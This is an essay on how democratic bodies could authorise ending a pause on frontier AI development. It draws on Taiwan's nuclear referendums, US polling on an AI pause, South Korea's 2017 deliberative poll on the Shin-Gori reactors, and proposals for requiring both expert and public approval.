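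Turnout was 29.5 percent, so yes votes had to make up almost 85 percent of all ballots to reach the threshold. If more than half the electorate votes, a majority of the ballots is always enough. The date of a referendum can therefore matter as much as its wording, since many more people vote when a referendum is held on the same day as a general or local election.

After a change to the law again allowed referendums alongside nationwide elections, voters decided a second nuclear question at the local elections on 28 November 2026. Turnout rose to 62.8 percent and the proposal passed, although the share of valid votes in favor fell from 74 to 62 percent.

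The new question was also much less neutral. Voters had to say whether they supported using nuclear power "to revitalise the economy" as a way of abolishing the "nuclear-free homeland" policy, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The wording included a benefit but no risk, and voters who wanted to end the policy for a different reason also had to accept the economic argument. The opposition Kuomintang had drafted the question, and the legislature, where it and an ally have a majority, approved it.

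| Date | Proposal | Yes | No | Yes votes as share of electorate | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Repeal the 2025 deadline for closing nuclear plants | 5,895,560 | 4,014,215 | About 30% | Passed, but the government still let the reactors close |
| August 2025 | Keep Maanshan running if regulators find no safety concern | 4,341,432 | About 1.5 million | 21.7% | Failed, but the plant's owner applied to restart it seven months later |
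| November 2026 | Use nuclear power for the economy and end the nuclear-free policy | 7,434,677 | 4,557,768 | 37.2% | Passed, but authorized no restart |

None of the three votes decided what happened to the plants. After the first, the economy minister announced that there would be no restarts or extensions, partly because of "strong public objection", although voters had just backed nuclear power by a clear margin. After the second, President William Lai said that one vote could not settle a scientific question like nuclear safety, but his government then moved towards a restart.

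A law the legislature passed in May 2025 had more effect. It allowed reactors to run for 60 years instead of 40, and the state-owned power company used it to apply for a new licence in March 2026. The regulator finished reviewing the restart plan in September, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026). The company still has to complete inspections and studies of ageing and earthquake safety, and the economy minister thinks the plant could reopen in 2028 at the earliest.

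Party history probably matters here too. Lai's Democratic Progressive Party has opposed nuclear power since its founding in 1986, while the Kuomintang built all three of Taiwan's plants, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026). By September 2026, when regulators were close to approving the plan, the Kuomintang was demanding that Lai apologize for the phase-out, according to Taipei Times' *KMT calls for DPP apology over nuclear power U-turn* (2026). The November vote was therefore on a policy the government was already abandoning, and some voters may have been judging the parties more than the reactors.

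The August 2025 referendum question is still a useful model for AI, because it asked voters for permission and left the safety finding to a regulator. A ballot on frontier AI could ask whether development may resume if an expert body finds the risk below a stated threshold. To avoid what happened in Taiwan in 2018, the law would also have to name the official who must act on the result and set a deadline.

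### What Americans tell pollsters about a pause

Nobody has held a referendum on starting or ending a hold on AI development, so campaigners cite polls instead. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the Statement on Superintelligence, commissioned the best-known one. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute's summary of the survey, reports that 64 percent of Americans wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or none ever. Only 5 percent wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible.

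That comparison is lopsided because it sets two combined answers against one. The pollster's report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), covers 2,000 adults interviewed between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It combines the two most cautious answers to get 64 percent. Combining the two most permissive answers, one of which was development through normal business processes, gives 16 percent, so a large majority still favors caution.

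Before answering, respondents read that many researchers expected superhuman AI to follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", but most people had probably never thought about the subject in those terms. Still, 72 percent of those who knew most about what current AI can do gave one of the cautious answers, compared with 49 percent of those who knew least, so caution did not come mainly from ignorance.

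The 64 percent also includes two groups who would disagree about resumption. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 percent of adults wanted superhuman AI never to exist, and 34 percent would allow it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Campaigners use the poll to justify a prohibition, but its results are also compatible with a comfortable vote to lift one. If everyone in the second group accepted an expert finding of safety, they and the permissive 16 percent would outnumber the people who say never by 50 percent to 30 percent.

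In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders-Casar bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that 68 percent supported the proposal, including a majority in both parties, and 25 percent opposed it. The 68 percent figure covers both policies, though someone could easily support a pause but not a permanent ban. Respondents were also judging a summary, because the sponsors did not unveil the bill until 23 September, two weeks after the poll came out, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

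A new organization that Bores launched after his defeat, which wants the public to have more say over AI, commissioned the poll that Gold reported in Semafor that month. Half of the 1,502 registered voters surveyed said that AI was moving too fast. Voters in both parties thought the American public should decide AI's future, not Silicon Valley billionaires, though that answer was very likely given those two choices. More surprisingly, AI came last when voters ranked 13 issues by how much they cared about them. Yet in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans said in September that they were concerned about AI as a possible threat to human survival. People can worry about AI when a pollster raises it and still vote on other issues, such as food prices.

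Bryson Gillette surveyed another 1,000 registered voters in late September, before the midterm elections. The survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The question about building it did not specify a safety condition that developers would have to meet, so it is a better guide to first reactions than to views on resumption.

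### The same ban with two different results

The clearest evidence of framing effects comes from a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. Its question, which is also closer to a capability hold than any of the others, described a ban under which building AI systems more powerful than existing ones would be "made illegal for the time being", until more research had proved them safe. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred a set of mandatory safety measures to the ban by 66 percent to 21.

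Voters' answers were consistent, since many people who most wanted safety measures would naturally have preferred a ban to nothing. But a campaigner for a hold could truthfully cite 63 percent support, and a lobbyist against it 66 percent opposition. Critics could also argue that the second question assumed the answer, because its safety measures would have to stop AI from evading human control, and supporters of a hold doubt that anyone yet knows how to do that.

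People seem more willing to support stopping AI development when the stop has an end condition. Hendrix compares two national polls taken about a week apart. When CBS News asked what AI companies should do about the speed of development, 12 percent said stop and 43 percent said slow down. When Quinnipiac offered the option of stopping "until their safety can be evaluated", 30 percent chose it, and another 47 percent chose slowing down until then. The polls differed in other ways, so the condition may not explain the whole gap.

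### What the 2026 midterms decided

David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded a nonprofit that warns of AI's dangers, thinks voters have already asked for a pause. *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) cites 41 local and state ballot measures on data centres among its evidence, 40 of which went against the industry. The Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who campaigned for an immediate moratorium on building data centres. Kelly Ayotte, the vulnerable Republican governor of New Hampshire, also called for a moratorium and won. Krueger argues that these voters were objecting to AI development itself, and cites polls in which Americans of all political views favour a pause.

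The usual explanation, which Krueger set out to rebut, is that people were angry about electricity bills and large buildings near their homes. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) partly supports this. In August, candidates from both parties were quicker to embrace a data centre pause than the Democrats' likely presidential contenders, because voters had turned sharply against the projects. Those contenders were avoiding the question of a pause on AI.

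The usual reading fits the ballots better, because they were about data centres. Someone who wants cheaper electricity and no change to AI research could have voted for all 40 measures. Hinojosa's supporters were also choosing a governor, who had views on schools, taxes and much else. Krueger may well be right about what people want, but the evidence for that is in the polls, not the election results.

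The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) suggests a third reading. In its June survey, 57 percent of voters said they would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one without AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent would do so if the alternative came with safeguards on matters such as security, extreme risks and workers. Some voters may therefore oppose data centres because they oppose unregulated AI, and better rules could reduce that opposition without a pause.

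### Why a poll is not consent

Answering a poll is unlike consenting to surgery, where patients know which operation they are agreeing to and that the surgeon will act on their answer. Pollsters ask about AI in general, or about a bill in outline, while a resumption decision would concern particular systems, safeguards and estimates of risk. Respondents also have little reason to think hard, because their answers don't directly decide anything. And a sample of two thousand people has no authority to accept a risk for anyone else, even if their answers match what the rest of the country would have said. A referendum at least gives every voter the chance to take part in a decision, though a majority may not be able to consent for the minority.

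A poll also does not necessarily record a settled opinion. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion on it. Views on AI are surely more genuine, given how much coverage it gets, but many Americans have never had to weigh the danger of resuming against the deaths that a delay might cause. An assembly of citizens could spend months considering that choice, instead of reading a pollster's one-paragraph explanation.

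Polls are good evidence against claims that the public already supports rapid development. In the five national polls that Hendrix collected, each of which worded the question differently, between 55 and 77 percent of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to slow down or stop. The least regulated option also lost every time the AI Policy Institute offered it. A company would have trouble finding a survey that shows public approval for building superintelligence.

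There is much less polling evidence on who should make the resumption decision. Respondents to the October 2025 survey most often chose international scientific organizations and national regulators to determine whether and how developers build superhuman AI. By 2 October 2026, 74 percent of voters in another poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025) found that 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach in December 2025, but that voters agreed little on who should regulate AI. If these answers are a guide, many people who want the public to have a say would use it to give experts at least part of the decision.

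## Citizens' assemblies as the deciding body

Most people who answer a poll about AI have not studied the question. Members of a citizens' assembly, chosen by lot to mirror the population, hear evidence and debate it before making a decision. In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) introduces an interview with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, by noting that polls give only broad indicators of how the public might judge competing proposals.

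### From the lottery to the result

Organizers invite far more people than they need, because most decline. They usually choose members from the volunteers by stratified sampling, sorting people by traits such as age, sex and region and drawing a set number from each group. With a simple lottery, an assembly of 100 would include 40 women or fewer about one time in 35. Stratification prevents that, but it can't correct for traits nobody measured, and people who volunteer for weeks of discussion probably differ from those who don't.

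When public opinion is close, a larger assembly is more likely to reflect the majority view. If 55 percent of a country would favour resuming AI development after hearing the evidence, a randomly drawn assembly of 100 would still have a majority against it about 13 percent of the time, compared with less than 2 percent for an assembly of 471. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects AI tools that summarize discussions to let tens of thousands of people take part while still talking in small groups. An assembly of that size would nearly eliminate this sampling error, but not the bias from relying on volunteers.

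Members then read a briefing book and question expert witnesses, ideally from every side. They do much of their work in groups of about ten, where a moderator tries to stop anyone from dominating. At the end, assembly members vote on recommendations they have usually helped write. In a deliberative poll, a related method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, participants answer set questions before and after the discussions so researchers can see how opinion changed.

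Governments are usually free to reject an assembly's recommendations. In Ireland, the public made the final decision on abortion. In 2017, 64 percent of the voting members of a citizens' assembly supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, and in 2018 voters repealed the constitutional ban by 66 percent to 34. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, proposed random selection of citizens for AI governance and cited Irish assemblies that had led to referendums.

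### South Korea's decision to restart two reactors

South Korea used a deliberative poll in 2017 to decide whether to end a pause in building two nuclear reactors. President Moon Jae-in had promised to phase out nuclear power, and that July his government suspended work on Shin-Gori 5 and 6, which were 28.8 percent complete. Almost 4 million people live within 30 km of the site, compared with 160,000 around Fukushima, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017). But the builders had already spent about $1.4 billion. Moon promised to follow the poll's result "no matter what" (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*).

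According to Participedia, a database of public participation projects, a nine-member committee surveyed 20,000 people, of whom 5,981 were interested in taking part. The committee drew 500 of them, balancing the group by sex, age and existing opinion on the reactors. Balancing by opinion prevented whichever side was keener to attend from starting with an advantage. On 16 September, 478 people came to the orientation, and 471 stayed until the final vote.

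The members could watch 11 online lectures from 21 September and received a 70-page book a week later. The committee wrote the background chapters, and each side wrote its own case. The case for resuming came first in half the copies and second in the rest. Nuclear experts checked the numbers, but nobody checked the rest of the arguments.

The members then met from 13 to 15 October for four sessions. The first three covered the general arguments, safety and the environment, and the economy, and the fourth was a final discussion. In each session, both sides gave presentations, members talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, and each group prepared one question for each side. The speakers had two minutes to answer, their opponents two minutes to respond, and the speakers one more minute to reply.

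The surveys that asked for a preference gave these results, in percent:

| Survey | Resume | Cancel | Undecided | Resume, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, before selection | 36.6 | 27.6 | 35.8 | 57.0 |
| Third, at the start of the three-day meeting | 44.7 | 30.7 | 24.6 | 59.3 |
| Fourth, at the end | 57.2 | 39.4 | 3.3 | 59.2 |

When the final question removed the undecided option, 59.5 percent chose to resume and 40.5 percent to cancel. The share in favour had risen by more than 20 points and the share against by almost 12, but the balance among people with a view had hardly changed. The deliberation seems mainly to have helped undecided people decide, in much the same proportions as those who already had a view. However, people who switched in opposite directions could offset each other in these totals, and the committee's head told reporters that many members in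 their 20s and 30s had changed their views.

In *Why deliberative polling?*, Fishkin suggested also interviewing a control group from the original 20,000 at the time of the meeting. Comparing this group with the participants would help show how much of the change in opinion came from the deliberation and how much from the news.

On a broader question about nuclear power, 53.2 percent of members wanted to reduce it, 35.5 percent wanted to keep it at the same level, and 9.7 percent wanted to expand it. The majorities for restarting the reactors and for reducing nuclear power could have consisted largely of different people, since the figures guarantee only that about 13 percent of members wanted both (59.5 + 53.2 − 100). The Diplomat nevertheless interprets the two results as a majority for doing both.

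Moon accepted both results on 22 October. Construction would resume, and the government would plan no further reactors. Many environmental groups said they respected the decision. Opposition parties demanded an apology for the suspension, which the state nuclear company said had cost about 100 billion won (roughly $90 million).

### Whether the Korean members had a fair question

Critics thought the situation biased the members but disagreed about the direction. Some commentators said that halting construction first had pressured members to cancel. The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question* argues instead that the money already spent encouraged people to finish the reactors, although only future costs and benefits should have mattered. Most members had also heard for decades, at school and from the government, that nuclear power was the future.

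A hold on AI development could push members of a citizens' assembly towards either keeping it or lifting it. They might assume that the government had a good reason to stop development, or feel that it would be a waste to leave expensive data centres underused. Organizers could warn them about both mistakes, but members would find it hard to correct assumptions they don't notice they are making.

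Members complained most often that they had too little time to talk. An hour shared among ten people gives each six minutes, and the groups spent much of that hour agreeing on a question. With about 50 groups, full exchanges on all their questions would have taken more than eight hours a session, so most questions presumably went unanswered. Other critics thought the organizers had rushed the briefing materials and neglected people living near the plant. Selecting members in proportion to population gives a reactor's neighbours very few seats, even though they bear most of the risk. That problem largely disappears if a decision endangers everyone, but people whose jobs AI would replace could make a similar complaint.

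In one respect this is the best precedent for a resumption decision, because the government chose the method and promised to follow the result during the pause. But the technical problem was much easier. South Korea already had 24 working reactors, and the nuclear regulator would still have to license the new ones before they could operate. An assembly asked to lift an AI hold completely could not count on a later check like this.

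### A witness that rival powers could trust

Landemore and Tang want an assembly representing humanity to help companies and countries slow down together. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and the rest will then go hungry. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who expects somebody else to leave will take it. Many people instead describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

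Suppose, using invented figures, that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two countries, racing is worth 2 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *t* expects 4*t* from slowing down and 2 from racing, so it should slow down when *t* is above one half. Raising *t* from 0.4 to 0.6 would change its decision without changing its preferences. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust alone would not help, because the country would gain by racing even if it expected its rival to slow down.

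Landemore and Tang conclude that both sides need verification and a witness they can believe. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could provide the verification. But the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply, so the evaluators would not reassure a rival government. An assembly independent of companies and governments could be the witness.

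The race is a stag hunt only if its leaders fear catastrophe enough. Suppose winning alone is worth 25 percent more to a country than succeeding together, a catastrophe is worth nothing, and a shared slowdown is completely safe. If racing while the rival slows down carries a risk *r* of catastrophe, it is worth (1 − *r*) × 1.25, compared with 1 for cooperating, so racing is better whenever *r* is below 20 percent. A government that put the risk at 5 percent, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, would want to race even if it trusted its rival completely. A witness could not change that preference, but shared evidence of danger might.

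An assembly that both governments trusted as a witness could also help to end a hold, because neither would have to take the other's word that a new system was safe. But it would be no better than anyone else at finding a secret data centre and would rely on inspectors for the facts, so it would be more useful for setting the thresholds. Its independence would be hard to protect. If Chinese members were afraid to contradict their government, American officials would stop believing the assembly.

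### A consultation that starts with chatbots

A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had proposed a faster, three-stage way to involve the public. Landemore would prefer in-person meetings in as many countries as possible, leading to a global assembly, but doubts that there is enough time.

In the first stage, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people all over the world what AI should do and must never do. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and no government has two-way contact with so many people. Within months, AI models would combine the answers into an interim statement that shows where regions disagree. In the second stage, people would discuss the statement with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would feed into a global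 assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. The United Nations would be the natural body to convene the global assembly.

Landemore admits that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, because chatbot users may not represent humanity. The models that summarize their answers are also biased. The Economist compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent and tended to understate moral differences. The later stages are meant to correct such errors.

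The plan suits broad questions about the purpose of AI much better than a resumption decision. In the first stage, a company with billions of dollars at stake would use its own product to ask its customers whether it could build a more powerful one. That conflicts with the independence from companies that Landemore and Tang called for in September. The final text would also have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but has gained influence over decades. A government deciding whether to end a hold would need an answer sooner.

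### A council of 100

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a standing body with a narrower job. AI companies write documents, often called constitutions, that describe the values they train their models to follow. A council of 100 Americans, chosen by lot for two-year terms, would spend three months learning about AI and then select three of these constitutions. Only models that followed one of the three would qualify for federal contracts.

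The council would choose among existing texts from companies, research groups and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test how models trained on each text behave, and could reconvene the council if new capabilities made a text inadequate. Companies could ignore the council if they were willing to lose the contracts. In a later article, *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, Frazier and Reddie (2026) again argue that the public deserves a say over the values of AI systems that governments buy.

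Frazier designed the council for another purpose, but parts of it would be useful for ending a hold. Members serving for two years could follow a series of small increases in capability and see whether earlier predictions had come true. They could also choose among three or four complete exit plans, which is easier than writing one. The incentive would have to change, since a developer that expected to build superintelligence might be willing to give up government contracts.

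Random selection also avoids the low turnout that defeated an earlier experiment, in which Facebook let all its users vote on some of its policies. A hundred people with the time and a duty to study the question may represent the public better than the small fraction who vote. But two years also gives lobbyists plenty of time to identify the members.

### What assemblies on AI have discussed

Assemblies on AI have so far dealt with much smaller questions. In 2024 Taiwan held one on fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI-generated images of famous people. Tang recalls that the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people, who met at tables of ten. Participants had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea could go further, and AI systems only facilitated the discussions. That July, Taiwan passed a law requiring online platforms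 to verify their advertisers.

Snohomish County in Washington State brought together 40 randomly selected residents over three weekends to consider how the local government should use AI. They discussed bias, accuracy, the environmental effects of data centres, and ways AI could improve county services. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, they worked for about 25 hours each and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

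Companies have run their own exercises. Meta held forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries, on questions such as what chatbots should tell users and how long companies should keep users' data. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, collected principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans. According to Landemore, the model trained on them was less biased in some areas than the standard one. According to TIME's *Audrey Tang*, Tang and the nonprofit also introduced online "alignment assemblies" that year on the uses, ethics and regulation of AI.

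All these exercises show that ordinary people can discuss AI productively, but none asked them to weigh a risk of extinction against the benefits lost through delay. A mistake about county software is also easy to correct. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described a permanent global assembly that was being set up, but the assembly's first subject was climate change. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to make such assemblies part of international AI governance.

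Holding a global assembly too early could do harm. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post about one such plan, compares it to a world climate assembly in the early 1970s. Members might have considered air pollution urgent and climate change a problem for the distant future, and governments could have cited their conclusion for decades. The post also predicts that AI safety would not come up in most countries unless somebody raised it. An assembly on whether to end a hold would at least have a definite question, and organizers could call another one if the evidence changed.

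### Four tasks an assembly might have

In the Effective Altruism Forum post *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) distinguishes four tasks and recommends assemblies for two.

Assemblies are well suited to deciding what society values and how much risk it should accept, because these questions call for slow reflection, not technical skill. They can also review whether institutions acted properly. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialized knowledge and perhaps information that would be dangerous to share. They should not manage emergencies either, although they could decide in advance what officials may do during them.

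In a capability hold, an assembly would set the acceptable-risk threshold and experts would estimate the risk. The assembly could also limit officials' emergency powers, for example by capping how long they may extend a hold after an alarming discovery. Such limits would prevent situations like the one under MIRI's treaty, where a director acting alone could loosen the rules for 30 days.

The division is sensible but a little too simple. The Cambridge citizens' board shows that laypeople who have studied the technical arguments can set good precautions as well as state values. If experts wrongly lifted the hold and nobody could restore it, a later review would do little good, so the assembly would have to review how the experts reached their estimate before anyone acted on it.

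### Why anyone else should accept the result

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that giving an assembly the power to decide requires everyone else to defer to it blindly. Its members resemble the public when they arrive, but they are meant to learn and change their minds during the process. By the end, their opinions may differ greatly from those of the public, who must obey the decision without having heard the evidence.

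A Korean woman who opposed the Shin-Gori reactors and had no part in the deliberation would have known that 59.5 percent of the members voted to resume construction. But even if she was similar to the average member in age and background, she couldn't have known whether she would have joined them or the other 40.5 percent had she taken part. She could reasonably ask why the majority's conclusion should replace hers.

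One reply is that people also accept decisions by juries and legislatures without hearing all the evidence. Lafont answers that voters can choose and remove legislators, while jurors apply laws they did not write. A better reply is that outsiders can have good reasons to trust an assembly, because they can check that its members were chosen by lot, had no financial interest in the decision and heard both sides. The Korean committee put its minutes online, and television stations broadcast debates between academics, so the public could follow many of the same arguments.

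This is a reason to take an assembly's conclusion seriously, but it does not clearly give the assembly a right to impose that conclusion, especially when people who disagree could not later reverse the decision. Lafont still thinks assemblies can help citizens challenge official policy or draw attention to a neglected problem, with the wider public keeping the final say, much as Irish voters did on abortion.

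### Who controls the organizers

Even honest members can reach a bad conclusion if someone else chooses the question, the briefing material and the witnesses. A government eager to resume could ask "under what conditions should development restart?" and leave out the option of keeping the hold. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of using assemblies to oversee advanced AI, argues that random selection protects against capture, meaning control by the interests an institution should regulate. This is right about the members, since nobody can bribe them before the draw, but the organizers are as easy to influence as any other officials.

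Funding can also influence how assemblies are designed. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, ideas about random selection and deliberation have inspired AI companies to fund research on AI and democracy. The funding doesn't make the research wrong, but a company could prefer an assembly it helped to design over a legislature that can subpoena its executives.

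South Korea reduced the risk by letting opponents write their own chapters and having a university institute oversee the committee. An AI assembly should go further and let members call their own witnesses, hire advisers and add options to the ballot. Developers and their critics could each reject some candidates for the organizing committee, as lawyers in many countries can reject jurors.

### Accountability, delay and governments that ignore advice

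Voters cannot remove members of an assembly, who go home when it ends. This frees them from donors and party leaders, but it also means nobody answers for a careless decision. Moon's promise to obey the result shows how an elected leader can use an assembly to avoid blame. An assembly would be more accountable if its members had to publish their reasons and an elected official had to sign the final decision. Publishing members' names while they were still deliberating would probably help lobbyists more than voters.

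Assemblies are also too slow to stop a dangerous system at short notice. The Korean process took about three months, including 33 days of deliberation, and France's Citizens' Convention for Climate took about nine months. But the end of a hold is seldom an emergency. Organizers could draw and train the members while developers were still gathering evidence, so the assembly would add only weeks to the wait. It should still have a deadline, because delay may cause deaths.

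Governments may ignore an assembly's advice. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the French convention's proposals "without filter" but later rejected or weakened many of them. In 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Japan held a deliberative poll on energy in August 2012, which *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* (2014) describes as part of the government's formal decision process. The government then adopted a plan to end nuclear power by the 2030s, but a new government took office that December and dropped it.

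South Korea's experience was mixed. Moon followed the advice to reduce nuclear power, but his successor abandoned that policy after taking office in 2022. By January 2026, 69.6 percent of respondents in a Gallup Korea poll supported building new nuclear plants, and Asia Business Daily reported that the government was expected to build two. It is reasonable for a new government to respond to a change in public opinion, and any assembly's advice can go out of date.

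A legislature could make an assembly's vote binding so that the government could not ignore it. This seems reasonable for a vote against resuming, since a later assembly could reconsider. A binding vote to lift a hold completely would be much harder to justify, because a later assembly might be unable to undo what a few hundred unelected people had decided.

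## Requiring both expert and public approval

Under a double approval rule, development could resume only after an expert body found it safe to do so and the public separately authorized it. That authorization could come from voters, a legislature or an assembly. An assembly's vote to lift a hold would be easier to defend if it also required the expert finding to take effect. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for scientific consensus and public buy-in, which is close to double approval.

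### Four ways to share the decision

Double approval gives each body a veto over restarting development. Other arrangements share the decision without requiring both bodies to approve the restart. A public body could set the acceptable-risk threshold once, before any developer asks to resume, and development would restart when experts judged the risk to be below it. Or experts could certify that resuming is safe, and a legislature would have a fixed period to overrule them, as Congress had with military base closures.

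Experts could also have the power to block a resumption but not to authorize one. The public body would decide whether to resume, and its decision would take effect unless the experts objected in time. This suits testers, who are best at finding reasons to stop. But an expert body may fail to act in time because it is short of staff, evenly split or unable to get access to the model. Development would then resume, whereas under double approval the hold would stay in place.

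| Arrangement | Who frames the question | If the experts do nothing | If the public body does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double approval | Whoever drafts the plan that both bodies vote on | The hold stays | The hold stays |
| Public threshold, applied by experts | The public body defines catastrophe and sets the limit; experts choose how to measure the risk | The hold stays | The hold stays if there is no threshold yet; afterwards the experts' finding is enough |
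| Experts certify, legislature may overrule | The experts | The hold stays | Development resumes |
| Experts may block but not authorize | The public body | Development resumes | The hold stays |

The framing of a proposal matters a great deal under double approval, because both bodies vote on a plan that someone else may have written. If a developer proposed only to remove the limit, an assembly that would have accepted a one-step increase would have to either reject the plan or approve full removal. Either body should be able to return a plan with conditions attached, much as the Cambridge citizens' board added precautions to the research it allowed.

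The order of the approvals matters too. Parliament accepted mitochondrial donation in principle before the regulator licensed any clinic, so members voted without evidence about any particular patient. This order is reasonable when the regulator will check each small step. If the proposal is to remove a hold altogether, the public body should vote second, because it needs to see the evidence. By then, however, developers may have spent billions expecting approval.

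A public vote can also have less force than it seems to. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) grades how much power a company or government hands over to a democratic process. At level 1, the process only informs the company or government. At level 2, its decision stands unless the company or government amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand. At level 3, the decision is binding, and at level 4, a binding process starts automatically when a stated condition is met.

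Double approval needs at least level 3, because a government that could override the public's refusal would need only the experts' approval. Level 4 would also stop a government from prolonging a hold by never calling the vote. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving up the levels is risky if the process leaves participants uninformed or is easy to manipulate, since everyone could then be bound by a bad decision.

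### What a second approval does to errors

Suppose experts wrongly approve an unsafe plan to resume 20 percent of the time and a public body does so 40 percent of the time (all figures here are invented). If their errors are independent, both approve it 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 percent of the time. Suppose also that experts wrongly block a safe plan 10 percent of the time and the public body does so 30 percent of the time. Both then approve the safe plan 0.9 × 0.7 = 63 percent of the time, so at least one blocks it 37 percent of the time.

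| Who must approve | Unsafe plans that pass | Safe plans that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 20% | 10% |
| Both, with independent errors | 8% | 37% |
| Both, but the public body copies the experts half the time | 14% | 23.5% |
| Both, but the public body always copies the experts | 20% | 10% |
| Experts, then a coin toss | 10% | 55% |

Even a coin toss halves the number of unsafe plans that pass, so a fall in that number does not show that the public body has judged well. In this example, the public body does better than the coin on both counts, so its votes contain some information about safety.

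Whether a second approval is worth the extra delay depends on how many plans are unsafe. If errors are independent, the second approval stops 12 more of every 100 unsafe plans and 27 more of every 100 safe ones. If half of all plans are unsafe, requiring it is worthwhile when a wrong resumption is at least 2.25 times as bad as a wrong refusal (27 / 12). If only one plan in ten is unsafe, a wrong resumption has to be about 20 times as bad. Someone might consider a year's delay one hundredth as bad as a catastrophe and assume that every unsafe resumption ends in one. With one plan in ten unsafe, they would still want the second approval if a wrong refusal lasted less than about five years.

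Developers can usually reapply after a refusal, which helps safe plans but also unsafe ones. If both bodies judged each application independently of earlier ones, an unsafe plan with an 8 percent chance of approval per attempt would pass within three attempts about 22 percent of the time (1 − 0.92³), slightly more often than in one review by experts alone. A double-approval rule should therefore require new evidence with each application.

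The 8 percent is also a best case, because a public body that relies on the experts' report will repeat many of the experts' mistakes. The two groups would share fewer errors if the public body had separate advisers with their own access to the model, or if it considered a different question. For example, an assembly that asks whether a hurried company will follow the approved method may notice a problem that the people who tested the model did not consider.

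If the public body simply follows the experts, the error rates return to 20 and 10 percent, and the second approval adds no protection against error. It might still add legitimacy. The experts would have to explain their finding to people outside their field, and the public would have accepted a level of risk that no expert has special authority to choose. People who disagreed could see that somebody acting for them had the power to refuse, but that power has to be real. The British monarch must approve every act of Parliament and has not refused one since 1708, and few people think this approval makes the laws more democratic. A public body provides more than formal approval if it questions the experts before accepting their probabilities and then decides for itself whether the risk is worth taking.

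### The consensus condition on gene editing

Scientists have tried before to make the use of a dangerous technology depend on public approval. In December 2015, national academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington on heritable gene editing, which alters the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos in a way that a child can pass on. The organizers' statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), called any clinical use irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

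The organizers did not name anyone to measure that consensus. They acknowledged that each nation regulates activities within its borders, and asked the academies to create an international forum that would include patients, people with disabilities, faith leaders and members of the general public. The forum would discuss the issues and make recommendations, but would have no power to declare that a consensus existed.

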